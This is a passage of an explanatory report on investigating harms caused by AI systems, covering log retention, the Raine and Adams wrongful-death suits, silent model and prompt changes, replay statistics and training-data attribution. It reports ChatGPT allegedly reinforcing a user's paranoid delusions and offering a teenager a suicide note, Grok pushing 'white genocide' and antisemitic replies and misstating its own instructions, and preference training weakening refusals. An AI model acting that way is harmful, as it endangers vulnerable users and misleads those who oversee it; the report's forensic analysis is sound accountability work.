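Logs may be deleted before anyone investigates. Under the terms that Ezell and colleagues recorded in May 2025, Anthropic stored the inputs and outputs of organisations using its models for 30 days by default. It kept them for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies, or as the law required. Companies revise these terms, so investigators need the versions in force on the day of the harm and in the weeks after it.

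Because the longer retention period applies only to detected breaches, the log of a harmful conversation may be kept for two years if the safety software flags it, but is deleted after a month if the software misses it. Missed harms are exactly the kind that need explaining. The longer period also excludes harms from uses that break no policy, such as applying for a loan. Ezell and colleagues suggest extending retention according to the setting instead, for example when an agent helps people with financial decisions or can buy things through their accounts. I think this is better than relying on detection, because nobody has to notice the harm at the time.

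OpenAI and Anthropic both offer approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which the developer stores nothing by default unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and argue that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce misuse. Screening customers does less to prevent accidents. A respectable bank could easily qualify, and the only log of the electrician's application would then be whatever the bank chose to keep.

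Users can also delete their chats. OpenAI describes the permanent removal of deleted ChatGPT chats as one of its privacy tools. This is reasonable to offer, but someone harmed by another person's use of a chatbot has no control over whether that person deletes the chats.

Litigation can require a company to keep records it would otherwise delete. In 2025 a court order in the New York Times's case against OpenAI required the company to preserve user data. According to an OpenAI notice quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and developers' use of the models without a zero-retention agreement, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions. OpenAI later wrote that it would continue to store limited data from April to September 2025, solely to meet legal obligations. Some chats that would otherwise have been deleted may therefore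 have survived, even though the people in them had no connection to the lawsuit.

### A complaint that arrives too late

Suppose the bank refuses the electrician on June 10, and the developer's copy of the log expires on July 10. The bank keeps only the recommendation. In August the bank clears the old policies out of its retrieval store. In September another lender tells her about a default she has never heard of, and she complains.

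An investigator can still get the refusal letter and the credit bureau's record of what it sent, so the investigator runs the application again on the bank's present system. The system recommends refusal when the reported default is included and approval when it is removed. This appears to prove that the default was the but-for cause of the refusal, and that the applicant would have had her loan in June if the bureau had not confused her with another woman.

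She would not have had it, because the old policy would have stopped her in June anyway. Without the log, people have confidently reached the wrong answer. This is worse than having no answer, because they blame only the bureau and don't look for the other applicants with clean credit records whom the old policy also excluded.

Delays this long are common. The Philadelphia police did not hear about the false murder tip for 81 days. If a customer's agent had sent the tip under a 30-day default retention period, the developer's log would have expired 51 days before the police heard about it.

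### Suzanne Adams's estate and the missing chats

In early August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had been talking to ChatGPT for months. On December 11 First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft.

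The estate alleges that ChatGPT fed Soelberg's paranoia and directed it at his mother. According to the complaint, as recounted in Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, a blinking printer in her home office disturbed him, and ChatGPT replied that it was "not just a printer" but a surveillance device. When he wrote that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents, ChatGPT called this part of a coordinated assassination attempt.

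Adams never used ChatGPT, and her estate has only the parts of Soelberg's conversations that he made public. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*, describe several hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolls through his chats. The estate alleges that OpenAI declined to hand over the complete history and, according to Dataconomy (2025), that the company cited a separate confidentiality agreement. In its statement, OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking", promised to review the filings and described its work on recognising distress and guiding people towards real-world support, but it did not address the merits of the allegations.

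The videos are strong evidence that ChatGPT gave certain replies, but much weaker evidence of what did not happen. The estate alleges that ChatGPT never suggested that Soelberg see a mental health professional. Excerpts cannot establish this, because a single such suggestion in the unseen chats would refute it. Soelberg also chose what to film, and since he believed he had a divine mission, he had little reason to film replies that cast doubt on it.

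Collins and colleagues report that the public chats contain no specific discussion of Soelberg killing his mother or himself. That absence would be a stronger defence if the log were complete. But Soelberg chose which chats to make public, so it is still unclear what he and the chatbot wrote in the last days, which is the part that matters most.

Soelberg's estate has brought a separate federal case, which Daily Journal (2026) dates to December 29, 2025. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause it because of the state case, and on April 13, 2026 he refused. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. Lawyers for the mother and the son would each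 search the chats for material about their own client, so excerpts chosen for one case could easily omit what the other needs.

### Raine v. OpenAI

In Raine, OpenAI has given the court the full transcripts, and the two sides still disagree about what they prove. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they also allege that OpenAI documented the themes of his conversations and could stop dangerous ones or flag messages for human review, but never stopped his. If so, OpenAI's log should include the flags and any decisions that followed them, which would not appear in a copy of the conversations on his phone.

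OpenAI answered the complaint on November 25, 2025. It argued that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had written of recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company added that it had filed the transcripts under seal and that the complaint had quoted "selective portions" of them.

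PC Gamer reported that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, who also represents Adams's estate, called the response "disturbing". In a statement quoted in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, he argued that the company had no explanation for the last hours of Raine's life, when ChatGPT gave him a pep talk and offered to write a suicide note.

Both accounts could be accurate. A chatbot can refer someone to help 100 times and still fail in the final conversation. The total also doesn't show when the referrals happened. Two users might each mention self-harm in 200 messages and receive 100 referrals. For the first user, referrals follow half of the messages throughout, including 20 of the last 40. For the second, 98 referrals follow the first 160 messages and only 2 follow the last 40. A company could truthfully report "100 referrals" in either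 case, even though the safeguards had almost stopped working for the second user by the end.

Someone who works for neither side can use the complete log to count the referrals by date, read what came before each one and see whether the conversation simply carried on afterwards. It would be wise to define a referral before starting, because the two sides would surely disagree about whether to count a telephone number pasted at the end of an otherwise encouraging reply.

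The public may eventually be able to read much of the record. In an update on December 17, 2025, OpenAI wrote that the family had chosen to keep only selected parts of the transcripts under seal, and that the company would follow the court's decision.

The Raine case and the Adams estate's case now belong to the same coordinated group. On February 3, 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate twelve ChatGPT cases. OpenAI supported the petition, while Raine's father and First County Bank opposed it. The order paused every case until a coordination judge took over. During the pause, the two sides had to keep negotiating over outstanding requests for evidence, but neither could file a motion to force disclosure. *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (MLex, 2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman had approved the plaintiffs'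 leadership team by August 4. The litigation was still being organised a year after the Raines sued.

### A person's state of mind

A complete log would settle many of these disputes about what the chatbot wrote, but it is much less informative about the person reading it. OpenAI relies on Raine's messages about his earlier suicidal thoughts. It also relies, as MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports, on messages in which he wrote that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. The log proves that he typed these things, but only those people or other records can establish whether what he wrote was true and how they responded.

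A log can be good evidence of who raised an idea first. By the estate's own account, Soelberg suggested the poisoning and ChatGPT's reply enlarged it into an assassination plot. That would be evidence that the chatbot reinforced a delusion rather than started one. The distinction affects what a developer should fix, though reinforcement can still be a but-for cause of what follows.

A user's history of suicidal thoughts does not rule out a chatbot as a cause of their suicide, because a person can be at risk for years and survive until something else is added. A terrible reply from the chatbot also does not prove that the user would otherwise have lived. An investigator can sometimes run the model again with one message changed, but cannot test what the user would have done. The remaining evidence has to come from outside the system: medical notes, messages to friends, and the recollections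 of people who saw the user in the week of the death.

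## The exact version that was running, and whether the event can be replayed

Rerunning a conversation with one message changed is informative only if the same system produced the original replies. A product name can't establish this, because the company can change the system overnight and keep the name. "ChatGPT" and "the bank's loan assistant" each refer to a model, a system prompt, filters, settings and perhaps a retrieval store, any of which can change.

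Some model names are designed to refer to different models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes chat-latest as the name for the latest model available in ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced the name on May 28 and pointed it to a newer snapshot (a fixed copy of a model's weights) on June 24, August 6 and October 7. The same request to chat-latest could therefore have gone to four different models in five months.

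A specific model's name is more stable but can still mislead. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed an image-encoding bug that had made it worse at understanding pictures. OpenAI kept the same name. Suppose an assistant built on GPT-6 Sol misread a photo of a medicine label on September 24. Anyone who sent the same photo in October would probably get the right dose and might conclude that the patient had misread the answer.

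Settings and prompts can change around a model that stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, in spring 2026:

- From March 4 to April 7, the default for how much the model reasons before answering was medium instead of high.
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour.
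- From April 16 to April 20, the system prompt limited the length of replies, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3 per cent.

The first two periods overlap, so "Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code" referred to at least five configurations in under seven weeks. None of the changes affected requests sent directly to the model, so an investigator who tested it that way would have found nothing wrong.

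### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to the software and servers that ran the models:

| Fault | Effect | Dates | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Worse answers from servers set up for very long inputs | From August 5; fix deployed September 4 | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
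| A wrong setting on one type of chip | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | August 25 to 28, or to September 2 for Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| A compiler bug | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | From late August; change reversed September 4 and 12 | Haiku 3.5; possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The share of requests affected was very different from the share of users affected. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got many bad answers and others got none.

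An injured person can't tell from a rate like 0.8 per cent whether the fault affected them. Suppose, for illustration, that a misrouted request was ten times as likely as a correctly routed one to produce a dangerous answer. If a user got such an answer in early August, the probability that the request was misrouted would be about 7 per cent. In the worst hour, on August 31, it would be about 66 per cent. A record of which server handled the request would show whether it was misrouted.

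Without Anthropic's account, an outsider could have established that something was wrong, because Thai characters in an English answer are hard to explain any other way. The outsider might also have been able to show that the weights were not the cause. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude, and the second fault did not affect their platforms, so someone who sent thousands of identical requests to all three companies would have found the stray characters only on Anthropic's own service.

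The misrouting would have been much harder for outsiders to find, since nothing in an answer identified the server that produced it. Anthropic also struggled, because its tests missed the decline and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints rose sharply that day, but the company didn't at first connect them with the change.

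Anthropic's public explanation also changed within days. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, listed two faults on September 9. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on September 12 and described three faults on September 17. A user who got a corrupted answer from Opus 4 on August 26 would not have found the cause in the first notice.

### The change to Grok's system prompt

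xAI's explanation of Grok's replies about "white genocide" in South Africa was much shorter. The company's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, gives the time of the change as about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. Someone had altered the prompt of the Grok bot on X without authorisation, got round the company's review process, and directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI did not publish the wording, name the person or explain how the change had escaped review.

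In the nearly two days before that statement, reporters at CNBC and Gizmodo had already confirmed the pattern themselves. According to Newsday (2025), Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got an answer about white genocide. She reasoned that someone must have "hard-coded" the replies, because they made nearly identical points whatever the question, while chatbot replies normally vary.

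Her test was a sound way to rule out the users' messages as the cause, but it could not show whether the common element was the system prompt, a newly trained model, or a document the software added to every request. It also could not show who had made the change or whether the company had approved it.

Outsiders could not find out what had changed by asking Grok, because its answers conflicted. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok's response to CNBC denied that anyone had programmed it to promote the white genocide claim. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* describes other replies in which Grok claimed to have instructions to treat the genocide as real. A model has no record of changes made to it unless someone puts one in its input. X then appears to have deleted the replies, leaving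 outsiders with screenshots.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on, and two months later that record proved incomplete. On July 8, 2025, Grok began posting antisemitic replies. Simon Willison, the programmer who had followed OpenAI's data retention, read the published prompts and guessed that the cause was an instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI then removed instructions experimentally to see which ones mattered, and blamed others, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". As Willison pointed out, that line was missing from the published history. xAI was copying its prompts to the public page by hand.

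Willison also relayed an objection from another programmer, Ian Bicking, that a small change to the prompt would not make other companies' models produce racist output. Grok's training may explain why a few new lines had such a large effect, even if Grok would not have written the posts without them.

### What a change log must contain

To connect a harm with a change, an investigator needs the following for each change:

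- **The exact text or setting before and after.** xAI released neither for the May change.
- **Start and end times on each platform.** Anthropic's account dates the change that set off the compiler bug to August 25 in one place and August 26 in another, which would matter to someone harmed on August 25.
- **Which requests it reached**, with an identifier that also appears in the activity log. Otherwise the investigator has only a percentage.
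- **Other changes and experiments running at the time.** The three changes to Claude Code together looked like a general decline with no single cause.
- **Any earlier repair that it removed.** In December 2024 Anthropic had put in a workaround for a related problem. Engineers took it out in August because they believed they had fixed the root cause, and this exposed the compiler bug it had been hiding.
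- **Who approved it and what they tested first.**

A harm that begins just after a change may still have another cause. A better test is to reverse the change and see whether the behaviour stops, provided nothing else changes that day.

### The order in which evidence disappears

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will vanish first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order for AI systems:

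| Evidence, fastest to disappear first | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| 1. Chip memory while the model runs | Later computations overwrite it, sometimes within the same request |
| 2. The full text put together for the model | It usually vanishes with the request unless someone logs it |
| 3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Only a recording already under way can catch them |
| 4. Working memory of the server software | Investigators have few tools for reading it |
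| 5. Logs of requests and responses | The operator may never have switched them on |
| 6. The retrieval store | Staff keep adding, removing and re-indexing documents |
| 7. Saved records of an agent's actions and memories | The software may not have kept them |
| 8. The model's weights | Outsiders can't get them |
| 9. Training data and records of training | They usually stay with the original developer |

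They observe that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the person first affected to reach. They mean the last two rows, and they are right about causes such as poisoned training data. But for the old lending policy that would have stopped the electrician's loan, the best evidence is in the second row, and it may no longer exist by the time she complains.

They advise collecting the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if more durable evidence would prove more. An investigator at the bank should therefore copy the logs and the retrieval store on the first day and argue about the training data later. But this order reflects only how quickly evidence is lost when no one tampers with it, and a company can delete a durable file in seconds.

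### Version attestation

After an incident, a regulator may receive a transcript with a version label but have only the company's word that the label is correct. Version attestation would provide timestamped, verifiable proof of which model, settings and retrieved data produced a given output, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe it as a missing tool. Without it, outsiders have to assume that the model they are examining is the one that caused the harm.

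One way to build it is with hashes, short fingerprints calculated from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash. With each answer, the software would record hashes of the weights, system prompt, settings and retrieved pages, add the time and the answer, and sign the result. If the bank later produced a policy page, the electrician's investigator could calculate its hash and check whether the model had read that page on June 10.

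Companies can already hash and sign files, but that leaves several gaps:

- A signature proves that the company made a statement and that nobody has altered it since. The statement could still be false, because a company could sign the hash of one model while running another. Something outside its control, such as tamper-resistant hardware, would have to vouch for what ran.
- The record has to cover the servers and their software as well. In August 2025, hashes of Claude's weights and system prompt would have been identical on healthy and faulty servers.
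- Nobody can rebuild a model from its hash, so someone has to keep the files.
- No common standard exists. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but according to Dehghantanha and Homayoun it doesn't define version attestation.

### What a replay can establish

To replay an event, an investigator gives the recorded input to the recorded version and compares the new output with the original. The two may differ even when everything else is the same, because a language model usually picks each next word at random, weighted by probability. Some developers let customers reduce this randomness or read the probabilities. According to OpenAI's changelog, GPT-6 Astra allows neither, so an outsider has to replay the event many times and count how often the original result recurs.

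If a behaviour has probability p of occurring in each run, the probability that n independent replays all miss it is (1 − p)^n.

| Probability per run | 10 replays all miss it | 100 replays all miss it | Replays needed to bring this below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 29,956 |

For rare behaviours, the last column is roughly 3 divided by p. A lawyer who runs a conversation ten times and gets ten harmless replies has learned almost nothing about a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs. The lawyer would need about 3,000 runs, all harmless, to rule out a behaviour that frequent with 95 per cent confidence.

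Even then, investigators can conclude only that the behaviour probably occurs in fewer than one in a thousand runs under the conditions tested. At a rate of one in 10,000, a service with a million such conversations a day would still produce 100 harmful replies in that time. If a reliable log contains the harmful reply, no number of clean replays can show that it didn't happen.

Replaying a conversation 3,000 times without getting the harmful reply doesn't prove that a different version was running on the day. An unchanged system will produce some very rare replies across millions of conversations, and investigators hear mainly about the conversations that went wrong.

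The formula also assumes that the replays are independent and that the behaviour can occur in the test. With sticky routing, 100 replays in one session might all go to the same healthy server, and the investigator would learn little more than from one replay. When Anthropic's staff tried to reproduce the Claude Code bug of March 2026, an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most of their sessions. The company took over a week to find the bug's cause. If a test suppresses a bug completely, p is zero and more runs will not reveal it.

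The compiler bug of 2025 was even harder to reproduce. Its behavior depended on how many requests the chips were processing together, which operations came before and after, and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, so it is still unknown whether the bug affected that model's users. The company reversed the change there as a precaution.

A successful replay shows that the tested version can produce the harmful reply. To find out whether a change was responsible, the investigator also has to run the version without that change. Suppose the reply appears in 40 of 1,000 runs with a new system prompt and in 2 of 1,000 with the old one. The new prompt clearly makes the reply more likely, but about one in 20 of the harmful replies would have been expected anyway, and the investigator can't tell from the replays which ones.

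### GPT-4o, withdrawn before trial

The coordinated ChatGPT lawsuits in San Francisco, including those brought by Adam Raine's parents and Suzanne Adams's estate, concern GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would withdraw the model from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The withdrawal came ten days after the court agreed to coordinate the cases, while the litigation was still being organised.

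Conversations that began with GPT-4o now continue on newer models by default, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A relative who reopened a dead person's chat and typed a follow-up question would therefore be testing a different model from the one that person used, and would be adding new messages to the evidence.

Developers could still reach some versions of GPT-4o directly. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists February 17, 2026 as the removal date for chatgpt-4o-latest, the name that pointed to whichever version ChatGPT was using. OpenAI's current schedule keeps two text snapshots available until January 14, 2027. They are dated August and November 2024, so neither can include the changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's model in 2025, while Stein-Erik Soelberg was using it. Replaying his messages on them might show how the model family tended to respond, but a harmless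 result would not show that the version he used was harmless.

OpenAI uses "shutdown" to mean that a model no longer accepts requests through the standard service. Some developers may be able to pay for continued access after that, which suggests that OpenAI keeps at least some retired weights. OpenAI promises customers notice in its retirement policy, but the policy does not cover preserving models as evidence.

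Anthropic has gone further. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it pledged to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave safety, users' attachment to particular models, research and the possible welfare of the models as its reasons, and did not include evidence for courts.

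The pledge would still help an investigator if the company agreed to run the old model or a court ordered it to. Outsiders can't count on being able to run it themselves. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, continued access to Claude Opus 3 after its retirement in January 2026 is an exception, and Anthropic has made no similar commitment for future models. The pledge also covers only weights, so restoring Sonnet 4 perfectly would not by itself reproduce the faults of August 2025, which lay in the routing and the software around the model.

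Court orders to preserve evidence can also leave out what is needed for a replay. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) describes the May 2025 order in the New York Times's case, which required OpenAI to keep output logs. To replay a conversation from such a log, the families would also need the model snapshot in use on each date, its system prompt and filters, the user's stored memories, and the software that ran them all.

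## How the model was built: training data, feedback and objectives

A replay can show that a model tends to give a harmful reply, but not where the tendency came from. To find its source, investigators need build records, which are the developer's account of how it trained the model.

A language model usually learns in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the text in a huge collection, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller set of examples. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which a human rater or another model has marked one as better. Developers may also train it with a reward, a score that software gives each answer. Simpler models, such as those that score patients or borrowers, learn to predict a label, the value the developer has chosen to treat as the correct answer.

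| Build record | A harm it could explain | A harm it could not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and filtering | An image generator makes illegal images because its training data contained some | An assistant leaks data because nobody installed a filter |
| Definition of the label or reward | A score ranks sick people too low because it predicts something other than sickness | A search supplies the wrong document |
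| Instructions to human raters | A chatbot states wrong doses with confidence because raters had to mark down hesitant answers | A bias that the model had before any rater saw its answers |
| Fine-tuning data | A loan assistant copies the prejudices of the loan officers whose decisions it learned from | A credit bureau confuses two people |
| Order of training steps | A model stops refusing dangerous requests after a later stage | A fault that was there at every stage |

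The first row resembles a real case. *AI Data Transparency* (Worth, Snaith and colleagues, 2024) traces child sexual abuse images made with the image generator Stable Diffusion to LAION-5B, a public training set that contained more than a thousand images of such abuse. Because developers seldom disclose their training data, it was hard to find out which other models had been trained on the same set.

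Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, found a case that fits the last row. Its paper *Predictive data debugging* reports that preference training on two public datasets improved models' general performance but made them less robust to certain harmful requests. Ai2, the institute that built one of the datasets, was trying to make the best models it could. That dataset holds about 260,000 pairs of answers. To investigate, Goodfire needed the pairs, copies of the model saved during training, the training recipes and the evaluations, all of which Ai2 makes public.

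A reward can change a model's behaviour outside the setting where the developer applied it. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, its models' mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. An outsider might have blamed the personality's instructions for encouraging whimsy. OpenAI could audit the reward used to train the personality, and found that it favoured answers with creature words in 76.2 per cent of datasets, according to *The goblins are the paperclips*. The creature words had also spread to answers outside the personality. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and that model mentioned goblins more often than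 GPT-5.4 had, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*.

### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

In a much more serious case, the label caused the harm. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used. It gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme, and doctors were asked to consider those above the 55th.

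The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They held four kinds of record:

- **Inputs:** the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race
- **Scores:** the algorithm's result for each patient in each year
- **Objective:** the label, which was the patient's total medical costs in the following year
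- **Outcomes:** later diagnoses, laboratory results, blood pressure and actual costs

They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished, so an investigator can sometimes get a build record without the developer's help.

At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer programme by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

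The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the cost predictions understated their relative need for care. To explain the lower spending, the researchers point to barriers such as transport and work, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

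Without the objective, the other records could not have established that the developer had asked for a prediction of cost. The list of inputs left out race, so the algorithm would have appeared free of racial bias. Christopher Yoo notes more generally in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* (2024) that an algorithm's variables and weights may not reveal a bias that comes from the training data. The scores and outcomes showed that Black patients fared worse, but a model meant to predict illness could have produced the same pattern if it had seen too few Black patients or relied on incomplete diagnoses. The close match between scores and costs would have supported only a good guess that the model was built to predict cost.

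Knowing the objective also told the researchers what to change in an experiment. They trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data and varied only the label:

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
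| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the highest-risk group, at a modest loss of accuracy about cost.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to build the improvement into a later version.

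NIHCM's *Research Insights* reports that the researchers also offered free help with removing bias from other health-care algorithms. In 2024, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* still found no agreed quantitative method for assessing deployed models. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, proposed a measure to detect bias in health data before anyone uses the data to build a model. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the 2019 findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's national data largely resolve the concern about relying on one centre, but not the concern about relying on one algorithm.

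### Tracing a reply to its training examples

If the objective is sound, the fault may lie in particular training examples, and investigators can look for them with training-data attribution. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the harmful reply becomes less likely. This applies the but-for test to data, but testing each of a million examples this way would require retraining the model a million times.

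Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula, where z is a training example and z′ is the reply under investigation:

influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

1. L(z′) is the model's loss on the reply, a number that is higher the less probable the model finds it. The investigator calculates its gradient, ∇L(z′), which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight.
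2. The investigator calculates the same gradient for the training example, ∇L(z).
3. H, called the Hessian, describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights move. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H gives the direction and relative size of the shift in the weights if the developer had left the example out.
4. The investigator multiplies that shift by the reply's gradient, weight by weight, and adds up the results (the ᵀ stands for this step). A positive total means that leaving out the example would have made the reply less probable.

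Suppose a model has a single weight and 1,000 training examples, the two gradients are 2 and 3, and H is 4. The influence is 2 × 3 ÷ 4 = 1.5. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0015, the estimated rise in loss if this example were removed, which would make the reply about 0.15 per cent less probable.

The exact calculation is impossible for a large model because H has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 7 billion weights would need 49 billion billion entries. Researchers approximate H instead, and the methods that need the least computation ignore it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with a neural network.

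*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out that these methods are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer for a real training set. Sindlinger and colleagues created cases where they did know. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular feature, and selected test questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right. Then they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the feature. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86 per cent did. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the best result was 30 per cent, while an ordinary keyword search found them every time. For facts linking two names, such as a city and its country, at most 35 per cent of the top sentences mentioned both, though many of the rest were relevant in some way, such as by mentioning the city alone. Sindlinger and colleagues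 warn that such errors could lead to "unwarranted blame".

Influence scores have been more useful for sorting examples into groups. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its answers to a range of other questions were harmful. They then removed a fifth of the advice and retrained:

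| Advice removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | About 45% |
| The most influential fifth | About 40% |
| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% |

The scores clearly contained information, but no small group of examples was responsible for the harm. Training on only 5 per cent of the advice produced roughly the full effect. As with the two fires, removing any one example would change almost nothing, so a method that estimates the effect of removing one can give each a low score even though together they caused the harm.

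Paulo and colleagues also found that the most influential examples differed between families of models, and that scores worked best on the model that produced them. An investigator who can't get the developer's model therefore can't simply run the calculation on a similar public model.

Experiments with other attribution methods have given mixed results. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a model that began to comply with some harmful requests during preference training. Removing the examples the method flagged and retraining greatly reduced the behaviour. But *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, which tested several families of methods on broader behaviours, found that removing the top-scoring examples often worked worse than removing random ones. One possible reason is that too many examples contribute to a broad behaviour for a short list to include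 them all.

Attribution can therefore identify data that may have contributed to the harm, but showing that a particular piece of data did so requires retraining the model without it and comparing the result with a run that leaves out an equal amount of random data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports their claim. In a lawsuit, both sides should therefore agree on the method before anyone sees the scores.

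### Comparing weights before and after an update

If a harm began with a model update, an investigator with white-box access can subtract the old weights from the new ones to see which parts of the model changed and by how much. Comparing hashes would show only that something changed.

A large change is not necessarily an important one, so the investigator next restores the old values in one group of layers at a time and runs the harmful input again. If restoring a group stops the harmful behaviour and the model otherwise works normally, the change in that group was probably necessary for the behaviour. Some fine-tuning methods store every change in a small add-on, so the investigator can easily switch off the whole update.

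Subtracting the old model from the new one can trace a harm to a training step, but not to the data used in that step. The method depends on a "known good baseline", as Dehghantanha and Homayoun call it, because the subtraction may hide a fault that the old model already had. They caution that white-box techniques on large models are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce.

### Harmless-looking data with a hidden effect

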